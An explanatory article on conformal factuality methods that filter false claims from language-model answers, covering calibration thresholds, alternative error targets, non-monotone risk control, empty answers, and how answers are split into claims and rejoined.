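# Conformal factuality guarantees for language-model claims

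## What the guarantee says and how the method works

Conformal factuality is a family of statistical methods for removing false statements from text produced by large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Software splits a model's answer into separate statements, scores how reliable each one looks, and deletes those that score below a cut-off. Many fact-checking tools do something similar, but conformal factuality sets the cut-off so that the error rate stays under a chosen limit on average. The operator sets this limit in advance, for example by allowing no more than one filtered answer in ten to contain a mistake. Before the system goes into use, people check a batch of the model's answers for correctness, and a short calculation on those answers gives the cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), two computer scientists at Stanford University, introduced the approach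 in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

One of their examples is a short biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, which OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote in the winter of 2023–24. A claim, in this field, is one statement that somebody can check as true or false by itself. Broken into claims, the biography looks roughly like this:

| Claim in GPT-4's biography | After filtering |
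|---|---|
| Valpy is a Canadian journalist, author and lecturer | kept |
| His date of birth is July 30, 1942 | deleted |
| His birthplace is Toronto, Ontario | deleted |
| He is best known as a senior writer for The Globe and Mail | kept |
| He covered national and international news there | kept |
| He has written several books on Canadian politics and history | kept |
| He has taught journalism at several universities | kept |
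| He is a three-time nominee for the Governor General's Award | deleted |

Mohri and Hashimoto report that GPT-4's version contained falsehoods and that the filter removed them. But a deleted claim need not be false. The filter never looks Valpy up; it deletes whatever scores below the cut-off, true or not. They chose the cut-off for an error level, written α, of 0.2, and the guarantee that goes with it is a single sentence:

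*With probability at least 1 − α, no claim that the filter keeps is incorrect.*

Here that means at least 80%. "Incorrect" means that the reference, the text or body of knowledge against which the checkers judge claims, does not support the claim; for the biographies, the reference was whatever Mohri and Hashimoto could verify through Google. The standard applies to the whole filtered answer, so one bad claim among ten good ones counts as a failure. (Looser standards exist, and the next section compares them.)

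Models newer than GPT-4 still guess. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The test has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

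Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. That is a small risk for a single short question, but it grows with longer answers. If each of twenty claims in a biography had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, only about 36% of such biographies would be free of error. A benchmark average also describes only the benchmark's questions. Someone running a medical or legal service wants a limit on errors that holds for the questions their own users ask, and conformal prediction is a way to get one.

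### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a general technique for attaching guarantees to the output of any predictive program, and it predates today's language models. For example, a program might look at a photograph of a bird and assign a probability to each species. We start with 99 photographs whose species an expert has identified, called the calibration cases. We score each one by how badly the program did on the true species, for instance using the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that species, so a higher score means a worse miss. We then sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as a threshold. This threshold is a quantile, a value that a chosen share of the data does not exceed. For a new photograph, we list every species whose score is no higher than the threshold. The list contains the true species with probability at least 90%.

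This follows from counting. Adding the new photograph's score for its true species to the other 99 gives a hundred scores. If the new photograph is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and 90 of those ranks are at or below the cut-off. This is true however good or bad the program is, but a poor program produces longer lists.

The condition "no different in kind" is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling all hundred photographs into any order would not change their joint probability. It fails if the calibration photographs show garden birds and the new one comes from a rainforest. The underlying theorem, as Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) state it in *Conformal Language Modeling*, needs only exchangeable cases and a score that stays fixed during calibration.

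### Why lists of answers were hard to use

A model can score every species in a bird guide but not every possible paragraph of English. Quach and colleagues therefore sample answers from the model one at a time, discard any that look poor or too similar to an earlier one, and stop once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. Calibration sets the cut-offs for quality, similarity and confidence so that, with high probability, the set includes at least one acceptable answer.

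Their main example is the automatic reading of a chest X-ray. Two of the sampled reports wrongly mention edema and hilar congestion, and the third is acceptable. If the procedure returns several such reports, the doctor learns that at least one is probably sound, but not which. Mohri and Hashimoto criticize this family of methods because sets of texts are "difficult to interpret and act upon", and because the space of possible texts is so large that any such set can only approximate the true one.

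The complaint is fair for a chatbot, where a person reads one answer. It has less force when a later step can test each candidate, and researchers still pursue the approach. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also aims for a set with at least one correct answer. Quach and colleagues came partway to the later method themselves by also identifying individual phrases and sentences that were likely to be correct on their own, with a guarantee for those too.

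### One answer that stands for a set

Mohri and Hashimoto kept the theorem and changed what the set consists of. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Lincoln's birthplace was Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln's birthplace was in Kentucky", and the reverse does not hold. They let an answer stand for the set of all statements that entail it. In symbols, with y for the answer and an arrow for entailment,

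E(y) = { y′ : y′ ⇒ y }.

The paper's example is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The reference answer, y\*, is Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky. For the answer "Kentucky", the set E(y) contains every statement that places the birth somewhere in Kentucky, including the farm. The set for "Idaho" contains only statements that place the birth in Idaho, so the farm is missing. In general, y\* belongs to E(y) exactly when y\* entails y, meaning the answer is correct. Guaranteeing that the set contains y\* is therefore the same as guaranteeing that the answer is correct, so the method can give the reader one ordinary sentence without writing out the set.

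In the bird example, a program that needed more safety listed more species. The equivalent for a language model's answer is to say less. "Kentucky" covers more possible answers than "Hodgenville, Kentucky", and "the United States" covers more still. Mohri and Hashimoto call this move to safer but less informative answers back-off. Their method deletes claims, while other researchers rewrite doubtful claims in vaguer terms, which a later section covers.

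Deleting claims enlarges the sets in the same way. Another of the paper's examples is a sentence about Lincoln that makes three claims: that he came from Idaho, that he was the 16th president, and that he was best known for a particular thing. A statement belongs to the sentence's set only if it entails all three claims, so the false birthplace excludes the truth. Deleting the birthplace enlarges the set, which then includes the truth if the other two claims are right. Deleting all three claims leaves an empty answer, and the set then contains every statement because any statement entails an empty answer. This matters to the mathematics because it means some cut-off is always strict enough to make an answer safe.

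### The steps

Most of the work happens once, before the system answers any user:

1. Collect n questions of the kind the system will face and have the model answer them. Mohri and Hashimoto took 50 from each of three datasets, covering biographies, search-engine questions and mathematics problems.
2. Split each answer into claims and score every claim. A higher score means that the claim seems more reliable.
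3. Have a labeller, either a person or a program, mark each claim correct or incorrect against the reference.
4. Find each answer's conformity score, the lowest threshold at which no incorrect claim survives. Sort the n conformity scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With 50 answers and α = 0.2 that is the 41st smallest.

The section on setting the threshold gives the full algorithm and its proof; *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compresses the calculation into two formulas, one for the conformity score and one for the quantile. When a new question arrives, the system does the following:

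1. Generate an answer.
2. Split it into claims.
3. Score each claim by the same method as before.
4. Keep the claims that score above τ and delete the others.
5. Rejoin what is left into readable prose.

No one checks whether a new answer is true. Human judgement enters only through the calibration labels, and the score replaces it after that. The score that Mohri and Hashimoto found most promising comes from asking the model the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers support the claim. A birth date that changes between answers gets a low count. In their experiments, GPT-4 generated the answers, split them into claims, scored the claims and rejoined those that were kept, but the method needs no access to a model's inner workings and any model could be used instead.

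The guarantee also holds for any scoring rule. Mohri and Hashimoto included random scores among their baselines, and even those give a valid threshold. But random scores don't separate true claims from false ones, so a threshold high enough to remove the false claims would also remove most of the true ones. Because the labels are what control the error rate, better scores let the method keep more claims at the same error rate. On the biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's original answers contained no incorrect claims. Filtering with the sampling-based score at α = 0.2 raised this to about 80% but removed roughly half the claims.

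### What the guarantee leaves out

An 80% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it is an average over questions, so it does not give the filtered Valpy biography an 80% chance of being correct. Suppose half of a service's questions are about famous people and half are about obscure ones. If 98% of its filtered answers about famous people are free of error but only 62% of those about obscure people are, the average is 80% and the guarantee holds, even though a user asking about a minor politician gets a much less reliable answer than the 80% figure suggests. Mohri and Hashimoto list this among the method's limitations, and later researchers have built versions that hold separately for specified groups of questions. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so a threshold set using a small batch of checked answers can do somewhat better or worse than its target. If users start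 asking different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set, exchangeability fails and the guarantee may fail with it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name (a blues musician, a Texas politician, an American football center and a screenwriter) and said it could not tell which one the question was about. The filtered answer describes only the musician, Sleepy John Estes, and it meets the standard if everything in it is correct. But the filter removed the descriptions of the other three men and the warning that the name was ambiguous, so a reader looking for the football player might think there was only one John Estes.

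The guarantee's largest omission is usefulness, because an answer with no claims counts as correct. The filter removed every claim from GPT-4's biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, leaving only a statement that the model was uncertain and a recommendation to use a search engine. That is a sensible reply to a question the model cannot answer reliably, but a system that replied this way to everything would satisfy the guarantee at any α. How often the filter removes every claim depends on the claim scores, and *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, describes the method's effectiveness as critically dependent on them.

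Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that filtering claims out of a finished answer often leaves it incomplete or unhelpful, especially when claims depend on one another, and that filtering cannot recover an answer once too much has been removed. They also point out that the guarantee covers only the claims that pass the filter, so a language model that rejoins those claims into prose can add a false one. Their method changes which answers the model gives instead of editing them, favoring complete answers that score well. It keeps the same kind of guarantee and also counts a refusal to answer as correct.

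## Choosing which error to limit

The no-false-claim standard used for the Valpy biography is the strictest in common use. Meeting it requires deleting a lot of text, so researchers have also tried looser standards. To state them exactly, let r be the number of claims that the filter keeps in an answer and f the number of those that are false. Suppose the filter keeps eight claims in answer A, one of them false, two claims in answer B, both true, and no claims in answer C.

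| Target | Guarantee | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | P(f = 0) ≥ 1 − α | 2 of 3 pass |
| At most k false claims (here k = 1) | P(f ≤ k) ≥ 1 − α | 3 of 3 pass |
| At least a fraction a correct (here a = 0.8) | P(f ≤ (1 − a) × r) ≥ 1 − α | 3 of 3 pass |
| Expected false share | E[f / r] ≤ α, with f / r = 0 for an empty answer | 4.2% |
| Pooled false share | total f ÷ total r ≤ α | 10% |

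The same three answers have an error rate of 33%, 0%, 4.2% or 10%, depending on the target. A promise of "90% factual" therefore means little until the operator says which target it refers to.

The no-false-claim target suits a reader who acts on the answer as a whole, such as a patient following instructions, but it is harder to meet when the answer is long.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a more general loss, a number for how bad the filtered answer is, and guaranteed that the loss stays within a chosen tolerance with probability at least 1 − α. If the loss is the number of false claims and the tolerance is k, this becomes the at-most-k target. They set k = 3 for short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about people on Wikipedia, because they wanted meaningful guarantees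 for every subject, including obscure ones. For medical questions they kept the limit at zero. A fixed count suits long texts that people read for the gist, but it ignores length, so at k = 3 an answer consisting of three false claims passes.

Requiring a minimum fraction of claims, a, to be correct allows longer answers to contain more errors. Mohri and Hashimoto call this partial factuality and tried a = 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for search-engine questions and 0.8 for mathematics problems. The filter deleted fewer claims than under the strict standard, but Mohri and Hashimoto describe the gains as small. At a = 0.8, an answer with fewer than five claims still cannot contain a false one, so it gains nothing. The fraction also depends on how finely the software splits the text into claims.

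The expected false share, which statisticians call the false discovery rate, suits someone who reads many answers and cares about their average quality. It allows errors to be concentrated in a few answers, so a 10% average could mean nine answers with no false claims and a tenth that is entirely false. By Markov's inequality, a 10% average also means that at most 20% of answers can be half false or worse. Any filter that meets the no-false-claim target at level α also meets this one at level α, because an answer's false share is 0 if it has no false claims and at most 1 otherwise. A filter that meets this target may not meet the no-false-claim target at the same level.

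Pooling gives every claim equal weight, so long answers count for more and empty ones don't count. This suits someone building a database, who will use each item separately. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) uses a pooled share for items that a model extracts from medical documents, and sends items below the threshold to a human reviewer.

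### When deleting a claim raises the error rate

Deleting claims cannot add a false one, so f never increases as the threshold τ rises. A loss that behaves this way is monotone. The first two targets in the table are monotone, but the ones that use shares are not. Suppose the one false claim among the eight in answer A has the highest score. As τ rises and the true claims disappear one by one, the answer's false share climbs from 12.5% to 100%. It drops to zero when the false claim is deleted too.

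This breaks a step in the proof of the guarantee. Calibration ensures that, with probability at least 1 − α, a new answer's conformity score (the lowest threshold at which it meets the standard) is no higher than τ. This implies that the answer meets the standard at τ only if an answer that meets it at one threshold also meets it at every higher one. With a = 0.8, answer A meets the standard with all eight claims but fails once four are left.

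Mohri and Hashimoto repair the step by redefining the conformity score as the lowest threshold at which the answer passes and above which it always passes. This restores the guarantee but loses part of the benefit of the looser standard. If A's false claim ranks among the top four by score, A fails at some threshold, so its conformity score is as high as under the no-false-claim target. If the false claim ranks fifth or lower, the filter can keep the whole answer. The looser standard therefore helps only when the false claim's score was already fairly low, which may be why the gains were small, although Mohri and Hashimoto do not give a reason.

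The expected false share is an average, so limiting it requires a different calibration method, conformal risk control. For each threshold, the method adds up the false shares of the n calibration answers, adds 1 in case the new answer is entirely false, and divides by n + 1. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the result is at most α. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the shares can add up to at most 9. The method is valid for monotone losses, but Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that it can fail arbitrarily badly for others.

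*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyzes a counterexample in which many bad thresholds each have a chance to look good by luck. Suppose a hundred thresholds all have a true error rate of 30%, one stricter threshold deletes everything, and results at different thresholds are independent. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, a threshold passes if it shows at most one error, which happens about 1% of the time for each of the hundred. The chance that at least one of them passes is about 65%, and the method then picks it. The resulting error rate is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%, nearly twice the 10% target. With 49 calibration answers, the error rate falls below 1%, because the bad thresholds pass so rarely that the method almost always picks the strictest one.

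A real claim filter is much less prone to this, because neighboring thresholds delete nearly the same claims and so tend to have similar chance errors in calibration. But the worst-case correction is large. For m thresholds and n independent calibration answers, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the excess over the target is at most of the order of √(log m / n), and that this rate cannot be improved in general for this selection method. With 100 thresholds, the bound is 5.6 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 1.8 points at n = 10,000. At n = 50, the number of answers that Mohri and Hashimoto labelled for each dataset, the same formula gives about 25 points, which is too large to be useful for a 10% target. The medical extraction study takes the lowest threshold that passes without making any such correction, so its guarantee does not follow from its calibration rule.

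*Conformal Policy Control* searches in the opposite direction, starting at the strictest threshold and moving down for as long as the adjusted average stays within α, so a chance dip in the average at a lower threshold no longer counts. The expected loss is guaranteed to be at most α + Kε, where K measures how quickly the loss can change as the threshold moves, and ε measures how far the chosen threshold shifts, on average, when one calibration answer replaces another. An answer's false share jumps each time τ passes a claim's score, so K may be very large, and the evidence for this loss is mainly experimental. On medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered, the average false share stayed at or below the target at every level tested, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the more cautious alternatives. One of those alternatives replaces each answer's false share with the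 highest share it reaches at any stricter threshold, which would be 100% for answer A because its highest-scoring claim is false.

A stricter way to search from the top is to test each threshold in turn. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) does this for systems that give a whole answer or none. At each threshold, the method adds a safety margin to the average error of the calibration answers that score above it. In the simplest version, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n′), where n′ is the number of those answers and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration fails. The search stops at the first threshold where the total exceeds α. Because the order is fixed in advance and the search stops at the first failure, testing many thresholds does not raise the chance of a calibration failure above δ. The proof does not need a monotone loss.

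The margin makes certification difficult. At α = δ = 0.1, a group of calibration answers with no errors still needs 150 members to pass. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the simplest margin certified 51 and the best of Kotte's three margins certified 80. In the main run, no certified combination exceeded its target on the test data.

In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) filter the claims that models make about images. They chose the share of false claims as their loss because they care about the proportion of wrong claims, not the number, and they apply a correction that accounts for every threshold at once. With 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, the correction loosens a nominal 10% target to as much as 17%. An operator with only a few hundred checked answers will therefore find it easier to guarantee a limit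 on the number of false claims than on their share.

### Empty answers

An empty answer meets every per-answer target in the table. The method needs this so that some threshold is always safe, and Cherian and colleagues explicitly assume that an empty answer has zero loss.

The effect on a reader who does receive an answer is easy to work out. Let v be the non-empty rate, the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Every failure happens in a non-empty answer, so

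P(failure) = v × P(failure, given a non-empty answer).

The guarantee limits the left side to α. Dividing by v gives

P(no false claim, given a non-empty answer) ≥ 1 − α / v.

With a 90% target and 40% of answers non-empty, the guaranteed share of non-empty answers without a false claim is 1 − 0.10 / 0.40, or 75%. Out of a hundred users, forty receive an answer, and ten of those answers may contain a false claim. If only 20% of answers are non-empty, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and at 10% or below it is zero.

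This worst case is close to what happens in practice. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that if no two conformity scores are equal, the probability that an answer passes is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, between 9% and 10% of all answers fail. If 40% of answers are non-empty, between 22.5% and 25% of those fail. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on search-engine questions, which it answered using Wikipedia. At a 90% target, 51% of answers were non-empty and 85% of those had full support.

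Empty answers also lower the expected false share. Without the empty answer C, the average in the example would be 6.25% instead of 4.2%. Only the pooled share is unaffected by C.

The direct remedy is to limit errors among the answers that the system gives. Angelopoulos does this for systems that either answer or abstain, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention. Because each abstention contributes exactly α, an average loss of at most α means that the error rate among the answers given is also at most α. But this loss is not monotone, since raising the threshold can increase the loss from 0 to α by turning a right answer into an abstention. Angelopoulos therefore adds a correction, which shrinks as the calibration set grows and should be small if the confidence scores rank answers well.

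Such a target, which limits the error rate among answered questions to α, can force a system to abstain most of the time. Kotte gives the minimum abstention rate. Let μ be the error rate if the system answers everything, and p the share of questions it answers under the limit. Errors among the answered questions contribute at most αp to μ, and the unanswered ones contribute at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the system must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of questions. Five open-weight models that Kotte tested got 80% of search-engine questions wrong on average, so a 10% limit would require them to decline at least 78%. Better scores cannot lower this minimum. A filter that deletes claims can avoid it by turning a failing answer into a passing one that still contains some claims. This works only if the answer contains true claims that score above its false ones.

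### Claims that are neither true nor false

Counting errors also requires deciding how to treat claims that no reference settles. For example, GPT-4 wrote in a biography of Roxana Diaz, a Venezuelan athlete, that she is known for her speed, agility and determination. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the subjective ones as correct and the unverifiable ones as incorrect. This is sensible for biographies, where an invented birthday that nobody can confirm does more harm than a compliment.

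Some researchers count certain true claims as errors. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) label claims supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual and accept only the supported ones, so a true but irrelevant claim counts as an error. For medical questions, Cherian and colleagues count a claim as an error if the reference answer does not substantiate it, even if it is true.

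These choices change the results as much as the choice of target does. If one of the seven true claims in answer A were unverifiable instead, A would have two errors under Mohri and Hashimoto's rule. It would then fail both the at-most-one target and the 80% target, and its false share would double to 25%. Stricter labels also raise the threshold, which deletes more claims. Lenient labels let padding lower the false share. Adding eight compliments to answer A would halve its false share, from 12.5% to 6.25%, without removing the error. Padding doesn't affect targets that count false claims.

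### Harms that a count misses

Every target in the table gives all false claims the same weight. In an example from Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo answers a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The answer covers the recommended age, the two doses, the two-to-six-month interval between them, and the advice to consult a healthcare provider. A mistake about the interval could lead someone to get a dose at the wrong time, yet it counts the same as a mistake in a passing remark.

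The conformal factuality framework can account for how dangerous each false claim is. An operator could assign each claim a weight and define the loss as the total weight of the false claims that remain in the answer. That loss is monotone and is zero for an empty answer, so the guarantee applies. If a dosage claim weighs more than the whole tolerance, then with probability at least 1 − α the answer contains no wrong dose and only a few minor errors. This requires extra work during calibration, when someone must decide how dangerous each false claim is.

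Omissions, such as the lost warning in the John Estes answer, are harder to include in the loss. A loss that penalized missing warnings would rise as claims were removed and would be highest for an empty answer, which violates both of the framework's assumptions. Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that their loss penalizes only incorrect information and does not reward saying more. An operator could prevent the filter from deleting warnings, but then no threshold would make an answer safe if the warning were false.

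Systems that extract data can also count omissions as errors, because the labeller has a complete list of what the output should contain. Kotte's examples of serious errors include a liability clause that a model misses in a contract and a wrong medication that it copies from a clinical note. For extraction tasks, Kotte uses a loss of 1 − F1, where F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model extracted. Missed items therefore increase the loss too. The system withholds a doubtful output in full.

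Open-ended answers rarely come with such a list. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* offers a partial substitute, a measure of whether the filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. Because some answers lacked that information before filtering, a second version covers only questions where the original answer was sufficient, which isolates the loss that filtering causes. The measure would detect the deletion of a fact that the question asked for, but it could miss a deleted warning if the question did not ask about risks.

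## Splitting an answer into claims and rejoining them

Most of the targets above count claims, so their results depend on where one claim ends and the next begins. In practice, a language model splits the text into claims by following a prompt. Mohri and Hashimoto used a prompt of a few sentences to have GPT-4 break the text into small, independent claims, add no information, and return each claim on its own line with a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the text was short, GPT-4 could return a single claim.

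Later prompts are longer. The one in *FactReasoner* (2025), a system for checking long answers, has eleven instructions. Each statement must contain one piece of information, use names in place of pronouns, and keep the original wording where possible. The model must also copy factual errors unchanged. In a conformal filter, the score and threshold handle errors, and a splitter that tried to correct a date might replace a true one with a false one.

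*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets out three tests for a good set of claims. Entailment requires every claim to be true if the answer is true, so the splitter can't add information. Coverage requires the claims together to include everything checkable in the answer. Decontextualization requires each claim to keep its meaning when read alone, which usually means naming its subject.

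### How finely to split

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" makes four claims. The last is false, because she won the Chemistry prize in 1911. The table shows three ways to split the sentence and what would remain after a perfect filter, one that deletes every false claim and no others.

| Split | False claims | Share correct | What a perfect filter keeps |
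|---|---|---|---|
| One claim (the whole sentence) | 1 | 0% | nothing |
| Two claims (her birth, her prizes) | 1 | 50% | birthplace and birth year |
| Four claims (one per fact) | 1 | 75% | birthplace, birth year and Physics prize |

The finest split saves all three true facts. It does not change whether the original sentence meets the no-false-claim target, which it fails in every row. Several statements joined by "and" are true together exactly when each of them is true. With y\* for the reference and c₁ to c₄ for the four claims,

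y\* ⇒ (c₁ and c₂ and c₃ and c₄) exactly when y\* ⇒ c₁, y\* ⇒ c₂, y\* ⇒ c₃ and y\* ⇒ c₄.

Under the strict target, an operator can keep more text by splitting the answer into smaller claims, without changing the standard a given text must meet.

This is not true of targets that limit the number of errors or require a certain share of claims to be correct. Suppose the sentence also gave the wrong year for the Physics prize. The two-claim version would have one false claim, because both errors fall inside its claim about prizes, while the four-claim version would have two. Only the two-claim version would meet a target of at most one false claim. Finer splitting can have the opposite effect when the target is a share. With only the original error, the sentence is 50% correct when split in two and 75% correct when split in four, so only the four-claim version meets a target of 70%.

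Splitting also has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson start from the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags, divide it by state, and show that further division eventually leads to "California exists". Adding "Marie Curie was a person" and "Marie Curie won a prize" to the four claims would raise the share of correct claims from 75% to 83% without changing the sentence. Trivial claims like these do survive filtering. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered answers refers to a basketball player as "Donovan Mitchell, who is a person", probably because the splitter had produced that as a claim.

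The splitter must stay the same between calibration and use. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* lists a change of splitting model among the shifts that can break exchangeability. An operator who upgrades the splitter needs new labels, because the new model might not produce the claims that were labeled before.

### Where splitting goes wrong

A claim can lose part of its meaning when the splitter separates it from the surrounding sentences. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might mark it false after finding that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare. In another example, the original sentence calls a political adviser named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.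 If the splitter reduces this to the claim that Miller is an architect, a web page about a designer of buildings could appear to support it.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, sorted splitting errors into missing context, vague wording, excessive splitting and altered meaning. One of their texts, about the Russian Su-57 fighter, yielded the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which names neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects. Splitting can also lose qualifiers. If a text says a drug is approved for depression but not for anxiety, a splitter that drops "but not for anxiety" leaves a true claim without the warning a reader with anxiety needs.

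If the splitter misses a statement, the guarantee still holds, but the answer loses that statement, whether it was true or false. This happens because the filter builds the final text from the claims alone. A false claim that the splitter adds gets a score and, during calibration, a label like any other. Vague claims do more harm, because a labeller who has seen the whole answer may approve a claim based on an interpretation that the user cannot recover from the filtered answer.

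Overlapping claims make the filter stricter. Under the no-false-claim target, an answer's conformity score is the highest score among its false claims. If the wrong year for Curie appears in two claims, the filter has to delete both, and the higher-scoring one sets the conformity score. When this happens in many calibration answers, the threshold rises and the filter deletes more true claims.

Sometimes the splitter returns text that the software cannot read as a list. Rehman and Yeh have the model try up to three times. An operator needs a rule for answers that still fail, such as returning nothing, and must apply the same rule to calibration answers. Discarding the failures during calibration would make the sample unrepresentative of what users ask, since long and complicated answers are probably the hardest to split.

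Checks by hand suggest that most claims are faithful to the answer. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined the splits of 120 passages and found problems in 11, mostly minor ones such as a slight shift of meaning or an incomplete split. Correcting the splits changed the system's scores very little. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense.

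Readers can only catch claims that look incomplete, however, and the John Smith claim does not. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore checked claims automatically against web search results twice, once as written and once with the missing context restored, and counted how often the verdict changed. They compared their own splitter, Claimify, with three others on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, with GPT-4o doing the work in every case:

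| Splitter | Claims tested for entailment | Entailed by the answer | Checkable content covered | Verdict changed by missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

VeriScore lost nearly half of the checkable content, and a conformal filter cannot recover what was lost. DnD covered the most, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer. Missing context changed about one in eight verdicts regardless of the splitter, although readers found only 3% of claims hard to understand alone.

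### Whether splitting makes checking more accurate

Splitting an answer lets the filter delete part of it, and is also supposed to make claims easier to judge for the programs that score or label them. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker given a whole compound statement may overlook that the evidence contradicts one of its three parts if the evidence strongly supports the other two. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern in its error analysis, where multi-part claims were accepted on partial evidence.

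Splitting can also lower a checker's accuracy. Hu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so that guessing scores 50%. On statements from Wikipedia, the weak checker AlignScore improved from 54.8% on the unsplit text to 56.9% with the finest of three splitting methods, which produced about four claims per statement. The stronger checker MiniCheck fell from 80.0% to 71.1% on the same claims. On ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% without splitting, 67.3% with five claims per answer and 57.9% with nearly nine. After a model checked the finest split for errors and revised it, the score rose to 67.0%.

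The likely reason is that each additional claim gives the checker another chance to be wrong. A checker that rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, will reject at least one claim in 19% of fully true answers with four claims and 34% of those with eight. The strict conformal target has the same problem, since a single true claim wrongly labelled false can raise an answer's conformity score. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper behind the stronger checker, reported that splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, while checking took two to four times as much computation.

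The best size for a claim depends on the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) compared claims holding different numbers of facts in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. When checkers could look up evidence, one built on Llama 3 was most confident with one fact per claim, and a smaller specialized model was most confident with four. They also trained a small program to stop splitting when the checker's confidence stopped rising. On answers from the search service Perplexity, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points for claims holding two or four facts. On ChatGPT's answers, confidence rose but accuracy hardly improved overall. In one test on claims of four facts, the program's accuracy was 65%, compared with 89% for the best fixed method.

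The evidence a checker sees may matter more than the size of the claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators picked out the news passages relevant to each claim. Splitting improved verdicts on the rumors when each claim came with its own passages. When every claim came with the same evidence for the whole rumor, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Splitting numerical statements into yes-or-no questions also lowered accuracy in *Think Right, Not More* (2025), mainly because some of the questions concerned side issues.

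For a conformal filter, a sensible default is to put one fact in each claim, keep names and qualifiers, and look up evidence for each claim separately. Splitting further retains little additional text and gives the scorer and labeller more chances to make mistakes.

### Rejoining the kept claims

After filtering, a model turns the surviving claims back into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto wrote a separate prompt for this merger step for each dataset. The biography prompt presented the claims as true facts and told GPT-4 to use only those, and all of them if possible. If no claims were left, GPT-4 had to explain that it did not know enough to answer fully. The prompts for search-engine questions and mathematics also forbade additional reasoning.

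The guarantee for the finished text depends on an assumption about this step. With M(c₁, …, cₙ) for the text that the merger writes from n kept claims, Mohri and Hashimoto assume that

y\* ⇒ M(c₁, …, cₙ) exactly when y\* ⇒ cᵢ for every i.

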